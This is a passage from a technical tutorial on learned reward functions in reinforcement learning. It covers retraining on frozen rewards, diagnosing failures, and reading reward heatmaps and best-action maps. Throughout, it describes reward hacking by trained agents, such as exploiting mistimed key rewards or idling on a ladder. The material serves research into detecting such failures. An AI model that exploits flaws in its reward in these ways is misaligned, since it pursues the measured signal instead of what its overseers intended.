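The retraining test is a more direct check than held-out accuracy, which is a poor guide to policy quality. Researchers freeze the finished reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and watch what that policy does. Studies that collect all their comparisons before policy training do this automatically, because every policy they train is new. The 2017 procedure of Christiano and colleagues trains the policy and the reward together, so retraining is an extra step.

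McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that most studies don't train a new policy on the frozen reward and report only on the original policy, which was trained alongside the reward. They argue that if the reward can't be used to train a new policy, the method has learned a policy and not a reward. That may be enough for someone who needs one policy in one environment, but not for someone who later wants to use the reward with a better learning algorithm or a different network.

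### How a good policy can come with a bad reward

Suppose the robot in the five-square corridor starts on square 3, and early comparisons teach it to go right. It then stays near the charger, so new clips show only squares 4 and 5. Nobody compares pressing left against the wall on square 1 with anything else, so the network's value for that step is arbitrary. If that value happens to be 3, the original policy is unaffected because it no longer goes there. But a fresh policy, which starts by moving at random, soon bumps into that wall, gets 3 per step instead of the charger's 1, and stays there.

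If the original policy finds a loophole, clips of the bad behaviour appear in the next round of comparisons. People rank these clips lower, and refitting the reward closes the loophole, but these corrections stop once the reward is frozen.

The original policy also learned from a series of rewards. A robot might have learned to stand up from an early version, so the final version only had to distinguish good running from slightly better running. A new policy has to learn everything from the final version.

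### Atari games with a frozen reward

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports an early retraining test on nine games. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on a reward learned from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. A full run lasted 50 million steps and used 6,800 comparisons. In most experiments, a program simulated these comparisons from the game score. The compared clips made up less than 1% of the agent's experience.

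For each game, the reward model from the most successful run was frozen and used to train a new agent. A fully trained reward model should make learning easier, but the new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though using the reward model from the best run should have given it an advantage.

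In these three games, the learned return rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed. The agent was getting better at collecting the reward it was trained on, so weak policy training can't explain the fall in game score.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes partly to timing. In most games, the learned and true rewards agreed well when summed over 1,000 steps but less well over 25. An agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if the reward for picking up a key comes just before the agent touches it, the agent can keep earning that reward by stepping back and forth in front of the key. The sizes of rewards are also hard to learn, because a clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100.

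The fresh agents also had 500 times as long to exploit a single reward. They trained on the frozen reward for 50 million steps, whereas the original procedure refit the reward every 100,000 steps. The failures might therefore come from the longer uninterrupted training rather than from starting from scratch. Training the original policy further on the frozen reward would help separate the two explanations.

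Ibarz and colleagues found that policies persistently exploited the learned reward only when it was frozen. When comparisons were still coming in, the score sometimes dropped while the learned return rose, especially with noisy labels, but these drops were temporary.

### Better original policies, worse fresh ones

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes retraining fail. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, the running-robot task. Each run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. They simulated the choices with the Bradley-Terry model.

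McKinney and colleagues varied how long the policy trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps (1 million to 8 million in total), while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and then trained five new policies on each finished reward, which gave 50 policies.

Longer training between rounds produced better original policies but worse new policies trained on the frozen rewards. Anyone who judged the rewards by the original policies would therefore have preferred the rewards that were worst for training new policies.

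The clips used in the comparisons may explain this. With 8 million steps, most of them had a high true reward, probably because the robot already ran well after a few rounds. With 1 million steps, their true rewards were spread more evenly from low to high. McKinney and colleagues think that the 8-million-step reward model over-fitted to the high-reward region and so gave poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out flailing and has to learn to run.

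This explanation is plausible but untested. Adding clips of poor running to the datasets from long training could have tested it. The paper plots only the true returns of the fresh policies, so it is unclear whether those policies found loopholes in the reward, as in the Atari games, or stopped improving because the reward gave them too little guidance.

Longer training did not noticeably harm fresh policies in a 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to reach a corner, although the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a gradual decline is unlikely in such a small grid because the original policy either finds the best behaviour in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely.

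### Two rooms and five networks

The failure was visible in a second grid, which had 20 × 20 cells. A wall across the middle, with a gap two cells wide, split it into two rooms. The true reward ranged from −1 to 10 and favoured staying in the inside room. The reward model learned from 2,500 simulated comparisons of 30-step clips, a tenth of which came from random movement at the start.

McKinney and colleagues computed the fresh policies in this grid directly from the learned reward instead of training them, so poor policy training could not explain any bad behaviour. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

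When the reward came from a single network, some new policies did much better than the original ones, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same in both cases, so their performance did not reveal the difference.

The original policies mostly stayed inside the correct room, so the comparisons covered the outside room poorly. Reward heatmaps showed that the single network gave some places there spuriously high rewards. If such a reward is higher than any reward inside, the best policy under the learned reward leaves the correct room. Averaging five networks lowered these false peaks.

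A rough calculation shows how averaging can have such a large effect. Suppose the outside room has 200 cells, a network's errors there are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the reward inside is 2.7σ above the average reward outside. A single network then has about a 50% chance of giving at least one outside cell a higher reward than the inside. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to σ/√5, or about 0.45σ, and the chance to less than one in a million.

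Networks trained on mostly the same comparisons probably share some errors, which averaging can't remove. If the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to about 5%. McKinney and colleagues also warn that methods that help in small experiments may not work in larger ones. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network in their Atari experiments, so it's unknown whether averaging would have prevented those failures.

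### Rewards that could train new policies

Retraining on a frozen reward sometimes succeeds. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained policies on several learned rewards in a task where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. The table shows average true returns, with nine seeds for each fresh policy. The changed maze had the wall in a different position.

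| Reward | Original policy | Fresh policy, same maze | Fresh policy, changed maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | none | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from simulated comparisons | not given | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The reward learned from comparisons worked almost as well as the true one, even with the wall moved. For the two rewards learned from demonstrations, the original policies were good but new policies trained on the same rewards failed, so the problem is not specific to comparisons.

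Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) trained new policies on hand-written rewards that they had corrected using simulated comparisons (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*). The new policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. When they trained the policies for longer than during the correction process, the pandemic policy improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse.

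Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend retraining for the same number of steps as when correcting the reward. This is sensible for reproducing a policy, but it gives little assurance that the reward will work with a stronger learning algorithm.

### Diagnosing a failure from behaviour

If a new policy behaves badly, the cause may be the reward or the learning algorithm. The following steps help to tell which.

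1. Freeze the reward and train several fresh policies with different random seeds. As a control, use the same algorithm and number of steps to train a policy on a reward known to work in that environment, if there is one.
2. Watch the rollouts, which are recordings of the policy acting, for one movement repeated over and over.
3. Plot the learned return and the true return during training. If nobody has a formula for the true reward, ask people to judge rollouts saved at regular intervals, without showing them the learned returns.
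4. Compare the learned return of the bad policy with that of a known good one, using the same starting states, number of steps and discount factor. The good one can be a human demonstration, a hand-written controller or the original policy, if it behaves well.
5. Measure how far the fresh policy has moved from the comparison data. In a grid, count the share of its steps that land on compared cells. Elsewhere, train a classifier to tell its steps from the compared ones, as Tien and colleagues did.

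| Result | What it points to |
| --- | --- |
| All fresh policies fail, but the control succeeds | Probably the reward |
| All fresh policies fail, and so does the control | The learning algorithm, though the reward may also be bad |
| Some seeds succeed and others fail | Neither yet. The reward, if the failures have higher learned returns than the successes; the algorithm, if they have lower ones |
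| One repeated movement | Neither by itself |
| Learned return rises while true return falls | The reward |
| Both returns stay low | The algorithm, or a reward too flat to learn from |
| Both returns rise | Neither, so far |
| The bad policy has a higher learned return than the good one | The reward |
| The bad policy has a lower learned return than the good one | The algorithm, or a reward that is hard to learn from |
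| The policy has moved far from the comparisons | Neither by itself. If other steps point to the reward, poor coverage is a likely cause |
| The policy has stayed close to the comparisons | Neither by itself. If other steps point to the reward, suspect wrong labels or missing inputs |

Step 4 gives the clearest answer. If the bad policy has the higher learned return, that suggests the reward is at fault, as it was in the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues. If the bad policy has the lower learned return, the algorithm has failed to find a known policy that scores better on the learned reward. The reward could still be wrong in that case, because a third, undesirable behaviour might have a higher learned return than either policy.

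The rollouts in step 4 should be long because a learned reward may contain potential shaping, which adds γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) to the discounted return of a T-step rollout. Φ(first state) is the same for both policies if they start in the same state. γᵀΦ(last state) depends on where each policy ends up, but its effect shrinks as the rollout gets longer. With γ = 0.99, γᵀ is about 0.6 after 50 steps and almost zero after 1,000.

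Failed policies often repeat a movement because they collect an overvalued reward each time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe an agent that should water every tomato in a small grid by visiting each one. In the simulated comparisons, trajectories that visited more tomato cells always won, so after 1,800 comparisons the learned reward was positive for every entry to a tomato cell, including repeat visits. The policy stayed at a single tomato. In Tien and colleagues' Itch Scratching task, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. But some tasks, such as running or doing backflips, require repetition, so a loop is a reason to examine the policy more closely, not proof that the reward is wrong.

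Human labels complicate step 3. Ibarz and colleagues note that a poor score can also result from labelling mistakes or a difference between what the person wants and what the game's score measures. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person marked down clips in which the character died, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the person cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. In such cases, the score can fall even if the reward accurately reflects the person's choices, so a falling score does not necessarily mean that the reward over-fitted.

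### The maze policy that only moved down

Ward and colleagues finished learning the reward from 100 human choices before training any policy on it, so their maze experiment was already a retraining test. They reported results for the first two steps. All three fresh policies ended at the same distance from the goal, and the behaviour was to move down repeatedly. A control policy trained on the true reward ended closer to the goal but still far from it, so the algorithm could learn something in this maze, though perhaps not how to solve it.

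They did not report any policy's learned or true return, which steps 3 and 4 require, or how far the policies had moved from the comparison data. They could easily have calculated the true return because they had a formula for the true reward.

The most useful missing check is step 4, which would not have required any more training. It would have meant drawing a good route through the maze, adding up the learned rewards along it, and comparing the total with that of the policy that moved down. If moving down had the higher total, the reward was at fault, and if the route did, deep Q-learning had failed to find it.

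This matters because another policy in the study, trained on a different reward with repeated labelling and spreading, also ended at exactly 0.969. Both rewards may have favoured the same dead end, or poorly trained agents may tend to get stuck there. Without the returns, the heatmap remains the best evidence against the reward learned from 100 choices.

For step 5, they could have counted how many of the policy's positions were within one move of a position in the comparisons. If most were, the high reward for moving down came from a bad fit at positions the person had judged. If few were, it came from the network generalising to positions without data.

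### Costs and blind spots

Training new policies can cost more than collecting the labels. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari training run took about a day and cost $25 in computing, while 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. At those prices, training five new policies would cost $125.

EPIC takes less compute than training a new policy, but it needs the true reward or a trusted substitute, and it can miss errors on steps that its coverage distribution rarely includes. To demonstrate this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one everywhere except near one spot, where it was too high. On steps taken by an expert policy, its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.00005, but new policies trained on it had an average return of −30.4. On a mixture of expert and random steps, the distance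 was 0.397, which revealed the problem. *STARC* (2023) proves that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies reward models for images and captions, recommends instead testing how well a reward model picks the best of several samples from one's own policy. It reports that more accurate reward models do not necessarily pick better. This test takes much less compute than retraining, but it covers only what the current policy produces, not what it might produce after long training.

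People can also misjudge rollouts. In the Atari experiments with human labels, they gave the wrong answer in 5 to 10% of comparisons. Some faults, such as a robot straining its joints, can't be seen on video. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large joint forces from their robot tasks for this reason.

A reward that trains a good policy in one environment can fail in another, as it did in the delivery grids with new layouts. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three, instead of B.

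*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes similar cases in small grids. In one, a learned reward closely matched the true reward in its training environment but computed something different. In another, adding a second goal block distorted a learned reward's values, but the resulting policy was still good. In a third, the learned reward would have sent the agent towards an object that destroys the goal. Retraining in an altered environment, as Gleave and colleagues did by moving the wall, can catch some of these errors, but only if the wrong values affect the agent's choices there.

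## Reading reward heatmaps and best-action maps

A retraining test shows what a learned reward makes an agent do, but not which reward values cause any bad behavior. If two numbers describe the state, such as a position in a maze, a plot can show those values directly. This takes very little compute. A maze with 2,500 positions and four actions needs only 10,000 evaluations of the reward model.

### Drawing the maps

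1. Choose the states. In a grid, use every cell. In a continuous space, lay a regular grid of points over it, no coarser than the agent's step size. Leave out walls and other places the agent can't be.
2. Evaluate the learned reward for every action in every state. If the reward also depends on the next state, first work out where each action leads.
3. For the heatmap, decide whether to colour each state by the mean over actions, by the maximum, or to draw one panel per action.
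4. Normalise the values to fit the colour scale, and print the scale next to the plot.
5. For the best-action map, draw an arrow for the action with the highest reward, and mark ties as ties.
6. Draw the trajectories that people compared on top of both maps.

Most of these choices can hide a pattern or create one. For example, if the agent moves in steps of 0.02 but the plot has a point only every 0.1 along each axis, the plot shows one position in 25. It would probably miss a single position where the reward is far too high, even though a trained policy might find that position and stay there.

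The reward model also outputs values for places inside walls. These values are meaningless because, as Skalse and colleagues showed, the rewards of impossible steps can change arbitrarily without affecting the data. If one of them is extreme, it stretches the colour scale for the whole plot.

The mean and the maximum each lose information. If moving down earns 3 in some cell and the other three actions earn −1, the mean is 0, the same as in a cell where every action earns 0. The maximum is 3, the same as in a cell where every action earns 3. An over-fitted reward for one action, like the one for moving down in the maze, can therefore disappear from the mean heatmap and look like a generally good area in the maximum heatmap.

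Separate panels avoid this, as long as they share a colour scale. In small grids, a single plot can show all the actions. Gleave and colleagues split each cell into triangles, one for each direction, with a circle in the middle for staying put. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) also used one triangle per action to plot the rewards predicted by a learned model of a grid environment. Comparing them with the real rewards showed that the model rewarded the agent in the bottom right corner instead of penalising it.

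Normalisation usually means subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. If one unvisited corner has a reward of 100 and all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rest of the map gets the bottom 1% of the colour scale and looks flat. Cutting off the most extreme values restores the contrast but hides the peak that a policy would move towards, so drawing both versions is useful.

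A logarithmic scale shows differences between small rewards more clearly, but differences between large ones less clearly. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) plots a hand-written reward for stacking blocks on raw, symmetric-log and log-normalised scales. The reward is between −2 and 0 if the tower is unstable and between 0 and 20 if it is stable. Unstable results take up 9% of the colour range on a linear scale and about 27% with the common symmetric-log formula, sign(r) × ln(1 + |r|).

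Some plots use different colours for positive and negative rewards. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), for example, uses blue for positive and red for negative. This works well for designed rewards, but a reward learned from comparisons of equally long trajectories has an arbitrary zero point, so a region might be red only because of where training put zero.

In a best-action map, an arrow looks the same whether the best action beats the next best by 3 or by 0.001. Drawing smaller gaps with fainter arrows makes the difference visible. Ties are a more common source of false patterns, because many argmax functions return the first of several equal values. If "up" comes first in the action list, a region where the reward model has learned nothing fills with upward arrows.

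### Signs of over-fitting

| Sign | How over-fitting produces it | Harmless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High reward only in regions the comparisons covered | The network raised the reward along a few preferred trajectories and learned nothing about similar places elsewhere | The best places happened to be in the data |
| One action favoured across a whole region | A few preferred trajectories moved that way, and the network extended this to their surroundings | It is the right way to go from there |
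| High values where there are no data | The network extrapolated, and no comparison corrected it | The network generalised correctly, or the reward contains potential shaping |

The first and last signs can be recognised only with the trajectories drawn on top of the heatmap. If several preferred trajectories crossed a bright corner, the comparisons give its high reward some support, although the network may have assigned reward to the wrong steps. When no trajectory reached the bright corner, the network is extrapolating. In McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, for instance, the false peaks were in the room that the comparisons covered poorly.

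It helps to colour each trajectory by the share of comparisons it won. If most trajectories through a bright region lost, the reward model fits its training data badly there or some labels are wrong. Adding the trained policy's path shows whether the policy reaches the regions with suspicious values.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) includes a second heatmap for uncertainty. Its reward model predicts a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action. The model is trained to explain the feedback, with a penalty for moving away from a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In principle, the variance should stay high where the feedback gives little information. However, a network generalises its variances as well as its means, so low variance in a region does not prove that anyone compared trajectories there.

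Baur and colleagues plot the rewards learned from 256 simulated comparisons on a 10 × 10 grid. The comparisons covered more of the grid than two demonstrations did, but the team found that comparisons can produce high rewards for squares the agent often passes through, even if these are not the best places to be (the first sign in the table).

A learned reward can produce a good policy even when its heatmap looks bad. With 64 comparisons in the same type of grid, the learned rewards had an average EPIC distance of 0.627 from the true reward, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. EPIC ignores shaping, so shaping can't explain this distance. Yet policies trained on these rewards scored 78 on average, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is close to optimal. Many of the errors must have been in places where they hardly affected the policy's choices.

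### The best step is not the best plan

Each arrow in a best-action map shows the step with the highest immediate reward. The arrows may not match the agent's route, because an agent trained to maximise its return will accept a low reward now for a higher one later.

For example, suppose a corridor has five cells and the task ends when the robot reaches the goal in cell 5, unlike in the earlier corridor, where the robot could stay on the charger. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus potential shaping, with a potential Φ of −s in cell s and 0 at the goal.

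The agent then receives an additional 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for every step from cell s to cell s′. This term is −1.8 + 3 = 1.2 for going left from cell 3 and −3.6 + 3 = −0.6 for going right. In the table, the return is what the agent collects if it takes the given step and then follows the optimal policy.

| Cell | Reward for left | Reward for right | Best-action map | Return, left first | Return, right first | Optimal policy |
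| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | left | 1.66 | 1.73 | right |
| 2 | 1.1 | −0.7 | left | 2.66 | 2.81 | right |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.6 | left | 3.73 | 3.90 | right |
| 4 | 1.3 | 5.0 | right | 4.81 | 5.00 | right |

The best-action map points away from the goal in three of the four cells, but the optimal policy goes right everywhere. From cell 3, going right twice earns −0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.9. Going left forever earns 1.2, then 0.9 × 1.1, and then 0.1 per step against the wall. These wall steps add 0.81 in total after discounting, so the return is 3.0. Under the true reward, the two returns would be 0.9 and 0. The shaping adds 3 to both, so the ranking is unchanged.

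A heatmap of the maximum reward would show 0.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0. It gets brighter towards the goal, while the arrows next to it point away from the goal. Someone who saw only the arrows would probably reject this reward, even though it trains the right policy.

The cure is to solve for the optimal policy under the learned reward and plot that too. In a small environment with known rules, value iteration does this:

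1. Give every state a value of 0.
2. For each action in each state, add the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state.
3. Set the value of each state to the highest of these sums.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing, then draw an arrow for the best action in each state.

The first sweep counts only immediate reward, so its best actions match the best-action map. In the corridor, the second sweep turns the arrow in cell 3 to the right, the third turns the one in cell 2, and after the fourth all arrows point right.

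For a maze with 2,500 positions, each sweep takes 10,000 calculations. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 460 sweeps reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. A computer can do this in seconds. Ward and colleagues could have used this method to check whether moving down was the best policy under their over-fitted reward.

The resulting map is valid only for the environment it was computed in. Gleave and colleagues drew two rewards for a 3 × 3 grid, called Path and Cliff, which have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policy for Cliff changes to taking the top row, where the agent gets a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of falling off the cliff, which has a penalty of 4. If an agent might later face slippery floors or moved walls, it makes sense to draw an optimal-policy map for each case.

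### Which changes to a reward are harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) and traced some well-known bugs in hand-shaped rewards to added terms that did not come from a potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other addition is safe in every possible environment. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved that potential shaping is still the only safe addition when some facts about the environment are known, for example that it is a grid with walls in unknown places. This matters because a reward for a grid doesn't need to work in environments where the agent can jump between distant cells. Their proof requires that whenever two next states are possible, the agent could have a separate action for reaching each one.

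If a task can end, the potential must be 0 in every final state. If the goal in the corridor instead had a potential of −5, continuing the sequence −1, −2, −3 and −4, reaching it from cell 4 would earn only 1 − 4.5 + 4 = 0.5, while walking left for ever would earn 4.0. The optimal policy would therefore never reach the goal. The best-action map would point left in all four cells, and this time it would match what a trained agent does.

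### Searching for a simpler equivalent reward

Shaping also makes heatmaps hard to read. Two of the rewards Gleave and colleagues drew for their 3 × 3 grid look very different, but one is a shaped and rescaled version of the other.

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) therefore proposes simplifying a reward before plotting it. The method looks for the potential that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible, then plots the result. This doesn't change how the reward ranks policies, and any strange values left in the plot are not just shaping. The method only needs to evaluate the reward, so it works for any kind of reward model.

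Jenner and Gleave measured simplicity in two ways. The sparsity cost is the average size of the reward, |r|, over many steps, or the average of log(1 + |r|). It favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The smoothness cost is the average change in reward from one step to the next, again with or without a logarithm. Gradient descent then adjusts the potentials to lower the cost. They recommend showing people the results for several costs, because rewards can be easy to understand for different reasons.

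They tested the method on two 10 × 10 grids. In the first, the reward was 1 on a goal square in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. In the second, it favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They hid these patterns by adding shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random potentials. In every case, the search recovered a reward close to the original.

The search worked much less well for rewards learned from simulated comparisons in the same grids. The goal was somewhat easier to see afterward, but the plots remained noisy and hard to understand. Jenner and Gleave concluded that these rewards contained real errors, which potential shaping can't remove, and were not just complicated versions of the true reward.

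This is because the learned reward has many more values than the search can adjust. On a 10 × 10 grid, the search can adjust 100 potentials, one for each cell. The learned reward has 460 values, one for each step between neighbouring cells or from a cell to itself. If each value has its own independent error, the best choice of potentials removes at most 100/460 of the error variance, or 22%, which shrinks the typical error by only about 12%.

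Jenner and Gleave found more evidence in mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They plotted the reward over time as an expert policy drove the car. Rewards learned from simulated comparisons became simpler after the search but stayed noisy. As a control, they applied the search to shaped versions of the true reward, which came out simple and free of noise. The noise that remained in the learned rewards therefore probably reflected real errors in those rewards.

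Noise that remains after the search is a stronger sign of over-fitting than noise in the original heatmap. It does not show that the policy will be bad, because the errors may be too small to change any decision.

The simplest reward is also not always the original. In the five-cell corridor, the average absolute reward over the eight possible steps is 1.35 with shaping and 0.125 without. Another equivalent reward has an average absolute value of only 0.07. It gives 0 for every step right, and −0.07, −0.15, −0.17 and −0.19 for going left from cells 1 to 4. The sparsity cost without a logarithm measures total absolute reward, so it is lower for this reward than for the original, even though the original has fewer non-zero values.

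Jenner and colleagues later described a way to choose one version of a reward without a search. Among rewards that differ only by shaping, exactly one has the smallest weighted sum of squares, and solving a set of linear equations finds it. Plotting this version gives identical plots for rewards that differ only by shaping, which helps in comparing reward models, but the plots are not necessarily easy to read.

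Shaping can make the optimal policy easier or harder to learn, even though the shaped reward is equivalent to the original. Jenner and Gleave warn that an agent trained on the original reward may therefore learn a different policy from one trained on the simplified reward in the plot.

### When the arrows show the best plan

The reward with the average of 0.07 is the optimal advantage function of the corridor. The advantage of an action is the return from taking it and then acting optimally, minus the return from acting optimally from the start. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one, so the best-action map points right in every cell, like the optimal policy.

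In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) proved that if the highest reward in every state is 0, the action with the highest immediate reward is always optimal. No step earns more than 0, and a step that earns 0 is always available, so the best possible return is 0. An agent achieves it by always taking such a step, because any other step loses reward that later steps can't recover. This is true whatever the discount factor.

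People may compare trajectories by how good the choices in them were, as in the regret model from the delivery grid. A program meant to fit rewards to their comparisons will then fit an advantage function instead, because the regret of a step is minus its advantage. In that case, the best-action map shows the optimal policy, up to fitting errors, without any planning.

An agent can use such a function by always taking the action with the highest value, which the arrows show, or by training on the function as if it were a reward. Knox and colleagues compared the two methods in 90 small grids with simulated choices that followed the regret model. Both methods performed equally well in 1,005 of 1,080 runs.

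In the other 75 runs, small errors had moved the highest value in some states away from 0. Suppose that, in the corridor, going left earns 0.2 in cells 1 to 4, while going right earns 0.3 in cells 1 to 3 and 1.2 in cell 4. The best-action map is still perfect, because all the arrows point right. But an agent in cell 4 gets only 1.2 for finishing, whereas moving back and forth between cells 4 and 3 forever earns (0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.81) = 2.47. An agent trained on this reward therefore never reaches the goal.

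Knox and colleagues attributed the 75 differences to loops of this kind, which are paths that return to where they started. A trained agent never finishes if some loop has a positive total reward, at least without discounting, and always finishes if every loop has a negative total, even when it shouldn't. This rule correctly predicted which method did better in 73 of the 75 runs, and both methods were near-optimal in the other two.

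The problem is smaller if the comparisons include trajectories that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each additional step. In 30 random grids, this moved the highest values closer to 0, but not all the way. The same kind of data fixed the rewards in the delivery grid.

A heatmap of the maximum reward in each state is a convenient way to check whether to trust the arrows in the best-action map. If the heatmap is nearly flat, and close to 0 in tasks that can end, the arrows should be close to the optimal policy. Small deviations can still matter if they create a loop with positive total reward. In the shaped corridor, the maximum ranged from 0.1 to 5, which is a clear warning. A perfect advantage function produces a flat heatmap with no visible goal, so the lack of a visible goal does not mean that reward learning failed.

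Subtracting the highest reward in each state from all the rewards there makes the map flat, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it can change the optimal policy if people judged by the sum of rewards. In the 90 grids, it removed every difference between the two methods. In the shaped corridor, it would give going left a reward of 0 in cells 1 to 3, so an agent starting there could stay away from the goal forever without losing any reward.

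### Rewards that absorb the value of means

People can also favour a trajectory because it ends in a promising state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) showed that a reward learned from such preferences can be high for a step on the way to a goal, as if that step were itself a goal. This can be much worse than using advantages as rewards.

The paper's example has three states. In the waiting state, the agent can try to move on, but succeeds only with a small probability ε. It then reaches a middle state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the waiting state. The best policy always tries to move on. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

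The middle state has a low true reward, but its value is high because the goal is one step away. The table shows the result if the learned reward is nine parts true reward and one part value. Values and learned rewards are measured relative to the waiting state.

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

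Under the learned reward, the full cycle earns about 0.21 per step and staying in the middle state earns 0.96. A trained agent therefore stays in the middle state forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average in this environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Only the optimal-policy map shows the problem, which is that the agent will stay where it is. In a reward heatmap, the goal is bright and the middle state, at 5% of the scale, looks almost the same as the waiting state. In a best-action map that scores each action by the state it leads to, the arrow in the middle state correctly points to the goal.

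Advantages are less dangerous than values when used as rewards. A step earns its true reward plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one, so the agent gets credit for reaching a promising state, loses it on leaving, and gains nothing by waiting there. If the value itself is the reward, the agent collects it again on every step.

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where the best states are hard to revisit and where the agent can easily stay in a valuable state with low reward. They cite the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues as an example. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but the trained agent stayed at the top rung. The learned reward was high in places where people expected points soon, and the agent could stay on the ladder indefinitely.

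Whether a reward model learns advantages or values can depend on its inputs. Marklund and colleagues prove that a reward model that takes only states as input learns the value function plus a constant if people compare single steps from the same state and judge them by where they lead. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons that link all the states. The regret model predicts the same choices for these pairs if moves have no random effects. A reward model that also takes the action as input can represent advantages, but these comparisons alone don't fix the constant added to all the action scores in each state. The arrows would then be right, but the brightness of the heatmap would be meaningless, and the behaviour of an agent trained on the function as a reward might be too.

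## Inspecting a reward whose state space cannot be drawn

Reward heatmaps and best-action maps work in a maze because two numbers describe the agent's position. Most tasks need many more. If ten numbers describe a robot's joints and surroundings, and each can take 50 values, there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, states. Evaluating the reward in all of them would take about 3,100 years at a million states per second, and the result could not be drawn on a flat page. An observation in an Atari game typically consists of four greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. For a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 16 billion possible two-token answers.

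Evaluating the reward on random inputs doesn't help much either, because nearly all combinations of pixels are noise that no game displays. The reward for them is as meaningless as the reward for a position inside a wall. Inspecting such a reward therefore requires choosing a small part of it to look at.

### Five substitutes for a map

| Method | What to do | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
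| Gradient saliency | Compute how fast the reward changes as each input changes slightly | Which inputs affect the reward in this state, and in which direction? |
| Occlusion map | Blur one region of an image at a time and record how much the reward changes | Which parts of the image affect the reward? |
| Counterfactual input | Build an input by hand, even one that never occurs naturally, and compute its reward | Is a particular guess about the reward right? |
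| Reward over time | Plot the reward at every step of a trajectory | Which moments earn reward? |
| Two-dimensional slice | Vary two inputs, hold the others fixed and draw a heatmap | How do these two inputs affect the reward in this situation? |

A gradient describes only how the reward responds to very small changes. In the maze of Ward and colleagues, the true reward is exactly 1 everywhere within 0.3 of the goal, so its gradient there is zero even though the reward depends only on the agent's position. The sign of the gradient can be as informative as its size. In the feeding task, the sign should have changed at the mouth but didn't.

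Blurring removes information about exactly where something is or how it moves between frames. This suits large images, in which a single pixel hardly matters. But if the reward model can get the same information from two parts of the image, blurring only one of them may not change the predicted reward.

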